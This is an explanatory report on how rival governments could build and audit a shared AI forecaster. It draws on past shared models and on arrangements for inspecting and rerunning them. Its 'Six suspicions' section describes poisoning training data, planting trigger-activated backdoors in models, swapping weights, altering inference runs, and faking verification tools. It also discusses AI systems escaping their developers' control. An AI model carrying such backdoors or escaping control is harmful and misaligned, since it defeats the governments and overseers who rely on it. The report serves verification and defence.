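# Jointly built and auditable AI forecasting systems for rival governments

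## What is proposed, and why rivals would distrust each other's forecasts

A joint forecasting system is an AI system that estimates the probability of dangers shared by two or more rival governments, such as a war, an accident or the loss of control over an AI system. Each government can check the forecasts for manipulation. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have become fairly good at estimating how likely future events are. But a good estimate is of little use in a negotiation if the other side thinks someone has tampered with it.

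Suppose government A plans to launch a powerful AI system, and its forecasting model estimates a 2 per cent chance that the system will escape its developers' control within a year. Government B's model estimates the chance at 20 per cent, and B asks for a delay. Officials on each side notice that the other's number fits a motive, since B would produce a high number if it wanted to slow A down, and A would produce a low one if it had already decided to go ahead.

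Waiting for the outcome will not settle which forecast is better. If A launches and the year passes without an escape, that outcome had a probability of 0.98 on A's forecast and 0.80 on B's, so it favours A's forecast by a factor of only about 1.2. Ten independent launches at the same odds, all without an escape, would favour A's forecast by about 7.6 to one. An escape would favour B's by ten to one, but the harm B wanted to prevent would already have begun. The two governments therefore have to judge the forecasts before a launch, which requires knowing how each side arrived at its own.

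### From a question to a probability

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, run the model over text, and keep making small changes to the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The training recipe is everything besides the data that determines the final weights: the code, the settings, the random seeds (starting values for the computer's random-number generator) and the order of the data. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

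A model's weights are stored in files, and a hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one digit of one weight produces a different hash. Two governments that each hold a copy of a model can therefore check that their files are the same by comparing hashes over the telephone, but a match doesn't show whether the model's forecasts are honest.

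*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how an automated forecaster might use such a model. A user types a question in ordinary language, such as "Will A's new system get out of control?" The forecaster first turns it into several exact questions. In one, "out of control" might mean that a copy of the system is running on a computer its developers do not control. In another, it might mean that engineers have failed to shut down a copy within a week.

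Next the forecaster picks reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to supply a starting rate. Suppose (the figures are invented) that developers have launched 200 earlier systems of this general kind and 4 escaped, giving a starting rate of 2 per cent. If 3 of the 30 most capable of these escaped, the rate for that narrower class is 10 per cent. A forecaster can therefore raise the starting rate fivefold without lying, by choosing the narrower class.

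The system then searches for evidence in news, technical reports and perhaps private data that the user supplies. The model reasons about what it finds, usually by writing out intermediate steps, and adjusts the starting rate. If a worrying test result is three times as common among AI systems that later escape as among those that do not, seeing that result triples the odds of escape. A starting rate of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, rises to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. With a starting rate of 2 per cent, the same evidence gives about 6 per cent. A language model does not have to do this calculation explicitly, but its answer still depends on the starting rate and the weight it gives the evidence. Finally, the system reports a probability, with an explanation of how the exact question may differ from what the user had in mind.

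Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, explained the method in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A model whose training text stops in 2021 has not read about 2022, so developers can ask it what happened in 2022 and score its answers. They can let it reason at length, search and write code, and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make accurate forecasts more likely.

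This works best where outcomes are plentiful and mostly independent of one another, as in Shulman's example of predicting what will happen next year to each of a million workers. It works less well for large events, because there has been only one history. If a model whose knowledge stops in 2002 has its weights adjusted according to whether it predicted the 2008 recession, the adjustment also leaks information about later unemployment and public health, so questions about those no longer test its forecasting. Wars and AI escapes are much closer to the recession case. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters, but adds that their calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) is inconsistent, and that past rates help least with some of the most important questions.

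### Who has proposed it, and how far they have got

In the same interview Shulman called the ability of different parties to trust that an AI is honest "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". He meant that the parties, or people they trust, must be able to verify what the AI is doing rather than rely on its reputation. Most of his examples came from domestic politics. If a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and the answer favours OpenAI, officials have reason to doubt it even if it is correct.

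The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how the United States and China could both come to rely on one model. Shulman thought the problem fairly easy once the technology is mature, since each state could then train its own adviser from textbook knowledge, and he expected honest systems built separately to agree. The hard cases come early, when one state is well ahead. The state that is behind can do little to assess the leader's model, and the leader does not want to hand over the weights because much of its bargaining power comes from them. But a shared forecast of AI risk would also be most useful during this period.

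Wiblin suggested letting both sides inspect all the training data, then having each train the model from scratch and confirm that it gets the same weights. Shulman found this too optimistic, since people have slipped deliberate vulnerabilities into open-source software, where anyone can read the code. He did think that full records help, because each record is another place where a cheat can make a mistake. He also saw some use for a model that nobody fully trusts. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so the side that is behind might use its own weaker model to check the stronger model's arguments.

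Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) covers the diplomatic use in one sentence of a table: AI systems that people trust enough, and that have strong general track records, "could help to align expectations between parties". The essay's main argument is that people should speed up helpful applications of AI so that they arrive before the dangerous capabilities they are meant to counter. Other entries in its tables address similar problems, including negotiation tools that process each side's private information confidentially and AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. The essay does not explain how two hostile governments would come to trust any of these systems.

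The 2026 sketch describes in more detail how a forecaster would work, and predicts that governments and companies, more than consumers, would be the main users. It calls trust "a central challenge" and suggests that trust could rest on track record. That is a sensible basis for a ministry choosing among forecasting tools, but a weaker one for rivals. A thousand good forecasts about elections and grain prices are evidence of skill, but an owner who planned to cheat would want that record too. It does not show that the model will behave the same way on the one question where its owner has most to gain from a false answer.

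These proposals are only sketches, made in part of an interview, a line in a table and an essay presented as a sketch. None specifies who would hold the model's weights, what each side could examine, or what would happen if a check failed.

### Six suspicions

Officials in A and B can doubt each other's forecasts, 2 per cent from A and 20 per cent from B, on the same six grounds: slanted questions, tilted data, a wrongly trained or substituted model, hidden behaviour in the model, an altered run, and false secret inputs. A government that wants to shift the number needs to succeed at only one of these.

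The first source of distrust is the wording of the question. If A defines "loss of control" so that an escape counts only when it causes deaths, even a model that nobody has tampered with will give a low estimate, and A can publish it under a headline about escapes. The US and China have not yet agreed on these definitions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, lists possible topics for the two countries' talks in November 2026. The first is agreeing on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. The commentary argues that later coordination is impossible without a shared definition.

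Training data can bias a forecast in a way that is harder to see. Suppose A's model learned mostly from text in which A's own officials describe past incidents as minor. It will start from a low base rate for serious incidents, and an auditor who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. Planting material in training data to change the resulting model is called data poisoning, but data can bias a forecast without anyone cheating. A 1990 US report on the "Soviet War Scare" describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer model of the 1980s. The Soviet Union produced the model's risk forecasts alone, and its fears influenced the inputs. Such a system can turn a government's worry into a number that looks like independent evidence. The number then misleads that government first, and the rival has to deal with an alarmed government whose reasons it cannot see or correct.

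Suppose the question is fair and B has read all the data. B still has to trust that A trained the model on that data, using the recipe it disclosed, and that the same model produced the forecast. A could add a final round of training and leave it out of the records, or show inspectors one model and use another to make the forecast. If B holds a hash of the weights it inspected, it can detect a swap, provided it can also establish which weights the machine actually ran. But B cannot use the hash to check that the weights came from the disclosed data.

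A model could also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Shulman pointed out that developers can train a model to act normally until it meets a special stimulus that would never arise by chance. In the case of A and B, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the official name of A's new system. B could run ten thousand test questions and see only reasonable answers. Shulman compared this to Russia or China buying Windows. Their security agencies can search the software, and finding a single planted flaw would be reason enough to stop buying, but they cannot find every flaw, so a search that turns up nothing is hard to interpret.

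Even a sound model can give a false forecast if A alone controls the machines during inference. An operator could add instructions that B never sees, or remove certain documents from the search results. Language models' output is usually somewhat random, so the operator could also run the question fifty times and report the lowest answer. The software around the model, which handles searches and passes text in and out, can also contain ordinary backdoors, as Shulman noted.

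The last suspicion is that a government could enter false evidence into a forecaster that works perfectly. The best evidence about A's system is probably A's own secret test results. If A enters a doctored test report, the model will return a probability that would be reasonable if the report were true, and no inspection of data, weights or machines would reveal the lie. Forethought raises a related worry that automated analysis of public information would often be most valuable where the most is hidden, and that the tools themselves give people another reason to be selective about what they reveal.

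### Where diplomacy stands

Wiblin and Shulman had in mind the United States and China, whose governments now have an official dialogue on AI that starts from very little trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman said that a long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University takes place in "a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

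The earlier official talks between the United States and China went badly in a way that matters for any technical scheme. The United States sent a team of technical experts to Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two years passed without another official round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called that gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

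On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as speaking of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. After Xi's state visit later that week, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference has mattered little so far, but a forecasting question would need one term with one meaning.

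*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The subject matter is at least close to the case of A and B. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks.

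On 10 November Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official record comes to what a joint forecasting system would require, but it falls well short, because two governments can exchange testing methods without either letting the other test anything. In the same speech Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the countries.

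Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions matter for any plan in which each side repeats the training on its own machines, because the side with fewer chips may be unable to do so.

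A few days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The published terms of the dialogue and the incident channel contain nothing about forecasting, and no government had announced a joint forecasting system by early December 2026.

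## Models and assessments that rival states have already shared

Rival governments have not yet shared an AI forecaster, but since the 1970s they have several times relied on the same model, data or written assessment. The cases most relevant to AI forecasting are a cost model of seabed mining, a model of acid rain, the data centre for the nuclear test ban and two US-Russian threat assessments.

### A cost model in the Law of the Sea talks

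In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to collect nodules from the deep Pacific floor, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A United Nations conference on the law of the sea had to settle what the companies would pay a new international authority. Nobody had ever run such a mine, so the delegates arguing over how to divide the profits had no good way to estimate them.

In 1978, J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a model of the economics of an imaginary mine. It adds up the yearly costs of exploring, lifting the nodules, shipping them and extracting the metals. It then subtracts those costs, taxes and fees from expected sales to calculate the mine's rate of return, which a company can compare with the returns on other investments. The inputs were all estimates, but delegates could read them and ask how the return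 would change if the fee or the price of nickel changed.

*Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, describes how the model affected the talks. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted each company to pay an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The Indian delegate asked what his proposal would do and learned from the model that companies would have to pay the fee five years before their first revenue, which would make mining almost impossible. He agreed to reconsider. The American delegates, who had taken most of their information from the mining companies, learned from the model that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they also changed their position.

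A short calculation shows why the timing mattered so much. Suppose a company needs a 15 per cent return on its money, while the authority discounts future income at 5 per cent (both rates are invented). An initial fee of 60 million costs the company the full amount. If the company instead pays the 60 million in 20 yearly instalments of 3 million, starting in the fifth year, they cost it about 11 million in today's money and are worth about 31 million to the authority. Instalments nearly twice as large would be worth as much to the authority as the initial fee, but would cost the company about 21 million. The 1982 convention followed this pattern, with an application fee of 500,000 dollars, a yearly fee of 1 million and later payments tied to production or profits.

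Developing countries accepted a model from an American university, which is a little surprising. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations that used models and found that models can help when they appear independent and credible. Negotiators can then test proposals on a model that belongs to neither side, and an opponent can say that the analysis convinced him, which is easier than conceding. In this case no delegation had written the model, and Quaker and Methodist groups hosted a seminar where delegates could question the MIT team. The results probably helped most, because they showed that the mining companies could afford a fee, and someone biasing the model in the companies' favour would not have allowed that.

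The United States rejected the treaty even though delegates had agreed on the financial calculations. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) analyses both the bargain on mining finance and the US decision. The Reagan administration suspended its part in the talks in early 1981 to review the whole text, and its objections went well beyond the level of the fees. The model had helped delegates find a workable payment, but it could not help them decide whether an international authority should control seabed mining at all.

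A 1994 agreement set most of the financial terms aside, so the International Seabed Authority later had to work out new payments, and it hired a team at MIT to model them. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) describes this newer model. The team also compared other countries' models, including one from a Chinese university that it could not open. According to a document from the International Seabed Authority (2022), the Chinese group filled in a data template and answered all of the team's questions. The template let MIT compare the two sides' assumptions, but MIT could not confirm that the Chinese results followed from them. Publishing a model's inputs lets outsiders check them too. The marine scientist Thaler, who had no part in the work, noticed that some of the manganese prices looked odd in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more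 sense, fewer dollars* (2024).

### RAINS and the 1994 sulphur protocol

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, was a more deliberate attempt at neutrality. Scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded it in 1972 so that researchers from both blocs could work on shared problems. The US government withdrew its support for political reasons in 1982, and a private American academy took over the US membership.

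Acid rain was a suitable subject for an international institute like IIASA, because sulphur from one country's power stations falls on another's lakes and forests. In the 1980s IIASA's researchers built a model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), which ran on a personal computer. *Acidification in Europe* (Alcamo, Amann and colleagues) describes it as a set of linked submodels covering emissions, the cost of controls, the movement of sulphur through the air, and the acidity of soils and lakes.

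The calculation starts with fuel. A country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal containing 1 per cent sulphur releases up to 100,000 tonnes of sulphur, or 10,000 if filters catch 90 per cent. A table derived from weather data then gives the share of each country's emissions that lands on each square of a map of Europe. Adding up the contributions gives the total deposition in a square:

deposition = (share from A × A's emissions) + (share from B × B's emissions) + … + background

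The modellers compare this total with the square's critical load, the most sulphur its ecosystems can absorb without long-term damage. Finally, the program searches for the cheapest set of national cuts that brings every square down to a chosen target.

In an invented example, country A emits 500,000 tonnes, of which 2 per cent falls on a lake district. Country B emits 1 million tonnes, of which 1 per cent falls there. The lakes therefore receive 20,000 tonnes but can absorb only 10,000. Negotiators for the 1994 protocol worked from a scenario that closed 60 per cent of the gap between deposition and what an area can absorb, which here means reducing deposition to 14,000 tonnes. If both countries cut emissions by 30 per cent, the flat rate in the 1985 protocol, they meet this target by removing a total of 450,000 tonnes. If only A cuts, it meets the target by removing 300,000 tonnes. At equal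 cost per tonne, the second plan is a third cheaper, but A pays for all of it.

A therefore has good reason to question the 2 per cent, and the European system gave it ways to do so. The transport figures came from a joint monitoring programme with one modelling centre in Oslo and another in Moscow. National experts supplied and corrected the data on their own countries' fuel use and emissions. National centres mapped critical loads, and a Dutch institute combined their maps into a single European map.

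Governments could still skew their own numbers. A country that exaggerated the cost of its filters would get a smaller share of the cuts, and one that exaggerated how sensitive its forests were would get bigger cuts from its neighbours. But each input referred to something that other people could measure. Fuel use also showed up in trade statistics, monitoring stations measured the sulphur that arrived, and other countries could question critical loads that dropped suddenly at a border.

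IIASA recalls that negotiators without technical training quickly learned to use RAINS to examine the costs and effects of proposed measures. They could also compare it with other models. Gonzalez (2001), in *Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists two developed by researchers in Britain, ASAM and CASM. The competing models led to the same broad conclusion, that equal percentage cuts can waste money, so governments did not have to rely on IIASA alone for it.

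IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. The main change was that countries accepted unequal cuts based on where the damage occurred. Governments still bargained over the results, and several agreed to smaller or later cuts than the scenario assigned them. But *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that states had reached the 1985 agreement on acid rain and the convention on the ozone layer without any such model.

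Much of this history comes from the people who built RAINS, who have an interest in its success, but they do not credit the software alone. *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* (Hordijk, 1995) distinguishes the process of assessment from the model used as a tool. In the acid rain talks, governments needed years of meetings in which officials could argue over the model's inputs before they acted. A convincing forecast of damage was not enough, though Hordijk and Amann (2007) describe a common belief among applied scientists that it should be.

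### Common data and separate judgement under the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects data from a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories that record ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Countries host the stations on their own soil and might be tempted to alter the readings, so stations attach a digital signature to their data, which makes later changes detectable.

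At the CTBTO's International Data Centre, software picks out signals, matches those that seem to come from the same event, and estimates where and when it happened. Human analysts then correct the results. The centre filters out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasts, but the treaty leaves it to governments to judge whether anyone has tested a bomb. As the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice* explains, states receive the centre's bulletins, may also take the raw data, and run national data centres to study the events that worry them.

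A government that distrusts one station can use this access to test its suspicion. To locate a tremor, an analyst needs arrival times from at least four stations, because the calculation has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. If twenty stations recorded the event, the analyst can drop the suspect one and calculate again. If the location barely changes, it matters little whether that station's data were falsified.

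Some states lack the staff or equipment for this. The CTBTO helps national data centres install a software package called "NDC in a box" and offers training courses, according to its *International Data Centre*. Slides that the CTBTO presented in 2025 say the package includes, in principle, the functions of the International Data Centre itself, so a state can reproduce the centre's results from the same data and combine them with data from outside the network. The treaty's protocol is the basis for this help, according to the CTBTO's *Software for NDCs, Status and Future* (2025). The International Data Centre writes the software under the guidance of the member states, and the CTBTO restricts it to users those states have named.

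A state that reran the centre's analysis with the centre's own software would detect a false bulletin, but it would also reproduce any mistake in the code. The states with the most at stake have a further check. The United States, for example, has its own data centre and software, as well as sensors outside the network.

On 16 August 1997, when the network was still at an early stage, stations detected a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, and some US officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists inside and outside government used the shared data to place the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. By November the US government had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion, without Russia having to persuade anyone with its own figures.

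The arrangement is weaker when the data are ambiguous. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, and too few of the required states have ratified it for that to happen. Until then, governments that interpret a faint signal differently have no agreed way to inspect the site to settle the matter.

### The 2009 joint assessment of Iran

The US-Russian threat assessments are the closest of the four cases to a joint forecast. In 2007 the United States planned to place ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to guard against future Iranian missiles. Russian officials believed the real target was Russia. That year the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, gathered sixteen Americans and Russians in Moscow to see whether they could agree on the Iranian threat.

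The EastWest Institute's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential* is a joint assessment by an American team led by David Holloway and a Russian team led by Leonid Ryabikhin. According to its foreword, the people who commissioned it could not agree on Iran's intentions, so they asked scientists to establish Iran's technical capabilities first and left motives and policy for later. The teams worked separately and in joint meetings for more than a year, with money from private foundations and the Swiss foreign ministry, according to the EastWest Institute. They relied on open sources, so neither side had to reveal secrets and outsiders could check the evidence.

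The experts published their findings on 19 May 2009. They thought Iran could build a nuclear device one to three years after deciding to, but was at least six years from a deliverable nuclear weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran nuclear danger downplayed in reports*. They also thought Iran would need "at least ten to fifteen years" to master the technology for advanced intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles without outside help, according to the passage quoted in Satellite Today's *New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM* (2009). Intermediate-range missiles fly roughly 3,000 to 5,500 kilometres, and intercontinental ones fly further.

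The next day Iran launched the Sejjil, a two-stage solid-fuel missile. Solid fuel makes a missile quicker to fire and easier to move. The experts had written that they had no reliable information on Iran's work on solid-fuel motors, and the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs later quoted that statement against them. Open evidence had been hard to interpret. Six months earlier, Forden (2008), a missile analyst at MIT, had studied images of an Iranian missile and doubted that it used solid fuel.

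One of the American experts, Theodore Postol, responded within two weeks with *A Technical Analysis of the Sejjil Ballistic Missile* (2009). He measured the missile's height in successive frames of a launch video and found that its upward acceleration was about 1.59 times that of gravity. The engine also had to hold up the missile's weight, so its thrust was about 2.59 times that weight, or roughly 55.6 tonnes for a 21.5-tonne missile. Postol printed the frames and the measurements, so a Russian or Iranian engineer could measure the frames with a ruler and repeat the calculation.

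Postol concluded that the Sejjil did not change the long-range forecast. To carry a one-tonne warhead 5,000 kilometres with the same technology, Iran would need a missile of at least 65 tonnes, too heavy to move easily. A group of American and Israeli experts disagreed. One of them, writing in the Arms Control Association's *Showcase of Missile Proliferation*, argued that Iran could build a mobile missile of 34 to 35 tonnes with a range of 3,700 kilometres by doubling the weight of the first stage. Some of this dispute comes from the different ranges they used. A 3,700-kilometre range is enough to threaten much of Europe but well short of Postol's 5,000.

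Dvorkin (2010), a retired Russian general, praised the joint assessment in *Compromise in Threat Assessment* but thought that the two sides had compromised on the numbers. The joint experts gave Iran's Shahab-3M missile a maximum range of 1,100 kilometres with a one-tonne payload, while Russian specialists had calculated 1,500. Dvorkin also reported a Russian estimate that Iran could turn its satellite launcher into a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres and a half-tonne payload. His criticism deserves some weight because it went against his own government's argument that Iran posed little threat to Europe. It also suggests that a joint forecast should include each side's separate figures, since a single agreed number can hide a disagreement that readers need to see.

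US officials did not treat the document as neutral. Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that its criticism of the planned defences rested on inaccurate assumptions. The experts had made the document easier to dismiss by assessing Iran's capabilities and then also recommending against the deployment in Poland and the Czech Republic. Satellite Today pointed out that several American contributors were known critics of missile defence. A team drawn from both countries offers little assurance of neutrality if its members already agree on the policy.

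Barack Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech plan in September 2009 in favour of a different European system. The joint assessment may have contributed, but he cited newer US intelligence and better interceptors. The US and Russian governments also began official talks on a joint threat assessment, but the talks did not resolve their disagreement. According to a leaked cable quoted in the Arms Control Association article, a Russian delegate said in February 2010 that Iran lacked the industry to develop even a missile that could carry a one-tonne warhead 3,000 kilometres.

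### How the 2009 forecast turned out

The joint forecast has held up well on intercontinental missiles. Its ten to fifteen years ran out between May 2019 and May 2024, and Iran had not tested such a missile by then. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in February that US intelligence still thought Iran could take until 2035 to develop a militarily viable one.

American government analysts estimated in 2009 that Iran could probably develop and test an intercontinental missile by 2015 "with sufficient foreign assistance". Arms Control Wonk (2010) found the same sentence in every edition of the government's missile report back to 2000. The joint forecast looks much better, but the two do not contradict each other, because the Americans assumed that Iran would get enough foreign help and the joint experts assumed that it would get none. To settle the disagreement, the governments would have needed a forecast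 of how much help Iran would receive.

The intermediate-range forecast is harder to score. US officials cited in Holliday and Dowell (2026), *Iran Targeted Diego Garcia Base with Ballistic Missiles*, said that on 20 March 2026 Iran fired two missiles at the US-British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. One failed in flight, and the other did not reach the island after a US warship fired an interceptor at it. SBS reported that Iran denied responsibility. The launch came almost seventeen years after the forecast, which fits its estimate of "at least ten to fifteen years".

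But Iran may have been able to build a longer-range missile years before it launched one, since it had said that it limited its missiles to 2,000 kilometres by choice. It is also unclear which missile Iran fired. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates* (2026) lists the type with a question mark. Range also depends heavily on payload. Dvorkin's rule of thumb for the Shahab-3M was that each kilogram removed from the warhead adds about a kilometre, so a missile with a very light warhead can fly far without being a useful nuclear weapon. In November the Revolutionary Guard said that it had dropped its range limit, but it gave no new range and no evidence of longer-range weapons, according to International Business Times' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026).

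The experts did not specify a payload, a standard of reliability or a test for "outside help", so people on both sides can still argue about whether the experts were right. The forecasts about a nuclear weapon are even harder to judge, because their timelines start from any Iranian decision to build one, and outsiders may never learn the date of such a decision.

### The 2011 assessment of nuclear terrorism

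The second joint assessment dealt with nuclear terrorism, which both governments feared. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies in Moscow spent nearly a year on *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (2011). The Belfer Center later wrote that the participants included former leaders and members of the CIA and its Russian counterparts, though the document was unclassified. The participants judged the threat to be real and urgent, and called for more police and intelligence cooperation against nuclear smuggling.

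Agreement came more easily here, partly because neither side had a weapons programme that depended on the answer, and partly because a phrase like "real and urgent" doesn't specify a probability. One official could take it to mean a 1 per cent chance in ten years and another 20 per cent. But when former military, police and diplomatic officials from both countries met in Moscow in 2011 to simulate a nuclear terrorism crisis, the exercise revealed significant differences between the Russian and American approaches, according to Defense One's *New Report Says Russia, U.S. Must Do More to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (2013).

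### Conditions for trust, and the difference a neural network makes

Rival states trusted shared assessments most on narrow factual questions, such as where a tremor began or how a fee would affect a mine's profits, but that trust failed when the underlying dispute was about intentions. Moscow could not learn from an estimate of Iranian engine thrust whether the interceptors in Poland were meant for Russia. A joint forecast of whether an AI system will escape its developers' control might therefore help A and B agree on the size of the danger, but it would do little to reduce B's suspicion that A wants the system as a weapon.

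It also helped that governments could use the shared work and still make their own judgements. They could change an assumption in RAINS, leave a station out of a seismic calculation or refuse the emissions cut they were assigned in a scenario. Governments would probably never have accepted a model whose results were binding, however neutral its builders were.

Neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, differ from RAINS most in how much of them an inspector can understand. An inspector can read in RAINS that 2 per cent of A's sulphur falls on a lake district, and a meteorologist can say whether that is plausible. A single weight in a language model usually has no such meaning, and a forecast depends on billions of them together. In *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, Suutari, Amann and colleagues could analyse how uncertainty passes through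 RAINS from economic activity to the limits of ecosystems because every step is written as an equation. Nobody can yet do the same for the path from a sentence in a language model's training data to a forecast.

The inputs were also few enough for officials to dispute. A ministry could check the figure for its own country's coal use in an afternoon, while the training text of a large language model can run to trillions of words, more than any team could read.

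Cost also makes neutrality harder. A university group could build the seabed model, and a small country could run RAINS on an office computer. But few institutes outside the big companies can afford the computing power to train a leading language model, and most of those companies are in the United States or China. A neutral body might still run tests or hold records, much as the CTBTO does, though one of the rivals would probably have built the model.

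Governments can dispute some parts of an AI forecaster as readily as the inputs to RAINS. A and B can read the exact question, the past cases used to set the starting rate and the documents the system retrieved, and each can request a new forecast with one of these changed. They cannot read the weights in the same way, so they would need other grounds for trusting how the system gets from the evidence to a probability.

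## Choosing between joint building, inspection, rerunning and separate building

Governments A and B can divide the work of making and checking an AI forecaster in four ways. In joint building, they design and train one system together. In inspection, A builds the system and B examines its data, code and weights. In rerunning, each government repeats the work on its own machines and compares results. B can repeat the whole training if it has A's data and training recipe, or only the forecast if it has just the finished weights. In separate building, each government makes its own system, and officials compare their answers to the same question.

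American officials already rerun Chinese models on a small scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, was able to run DeepSeek V4 on rented machines. CAISI repeated a test of hard science questions and reproduced the result DeepSeek reported. It did this to rule out mistakes in its own set-up, but the same procedure could expose an inflated score.

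The table shows how far each arrangement would answer B's six suspicions about A's forecast, which secrets it would expose and what it would cost.

| | Joint building | Inspection | Rerunning | Separate building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted questions | Yes, if both approve the wording | Partly: B can object to the wording | Partly: B can try other wordings | Only if both agree on the wording |
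| Tilted data | Partly: both choose the data | Partly: there is too much to read | No: the same data give the same tilt | Partly: misses a tilt in both models |
| Wrongly trained or substituted model | Yes, if both watch the training | Partly: misses undisclosed training | Yes, if B repeats the training and gets the same weights | Yes: B relies on its own model |
| Hidden behaviour | No: either side could plant it | Partly: a search can miss it | Partly: misses anything planted in the data | Mostly: A would have to reach B's data or code |
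| Altered run | Only if both control the machines | No | Yes: B runs the forecast itself | Yes: B runs its own model |
| False secret inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Secrets exposed | Training methods and weights, to both sides | A's data, code and weights, to B's inspectors | A's data and recipe, or its weights | Only the forecasts and the reasons for them |
| Cost | One training run and a shared staff and site | One training run and a team of inspectors | A second training run, or a cheap repeat of the forecast | Two full development programmes |

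Rerunning is a weak check against biased data. If A plants misleading articles in the training text, B's rerun will produce exactly the same biased model. A match would show that A followed its recipe, but the recipe could still be unfair.

Separate building does best against most of the suspicions because B no longer has to rely on A's model. But B still doesn't know whether A's forecast is honest, and the two governments may end up with the same forecasts they started with, 2 per cent and 20 per cent.

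### The risks of working together

Joint building gives each government a chance to copy the other's methods or sabotage the work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues described four risks of joint research on AI safety in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could also help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let someone plant a backdoor in a shared tool.

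A joint forecaster would carry all four risks. Methods that teach a model to predict a rival's moves would also help military planners. Secrets could leak through the questions themselves. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that estimating the danger AI-assisted hacking poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would show to a rival.

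Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or the testing of models. This suggests that A and B should write the questions and build the checking tools together but keep their models separate. Bucknall and colleagues also warned that checking tools could contain "verification backdoors" that let a government fake compliance. For example, a program that compares hashes could report a match whenever it is given a particular file. They suggested developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. A hash checker is also short enough for each side to write its own, unlike a language model.

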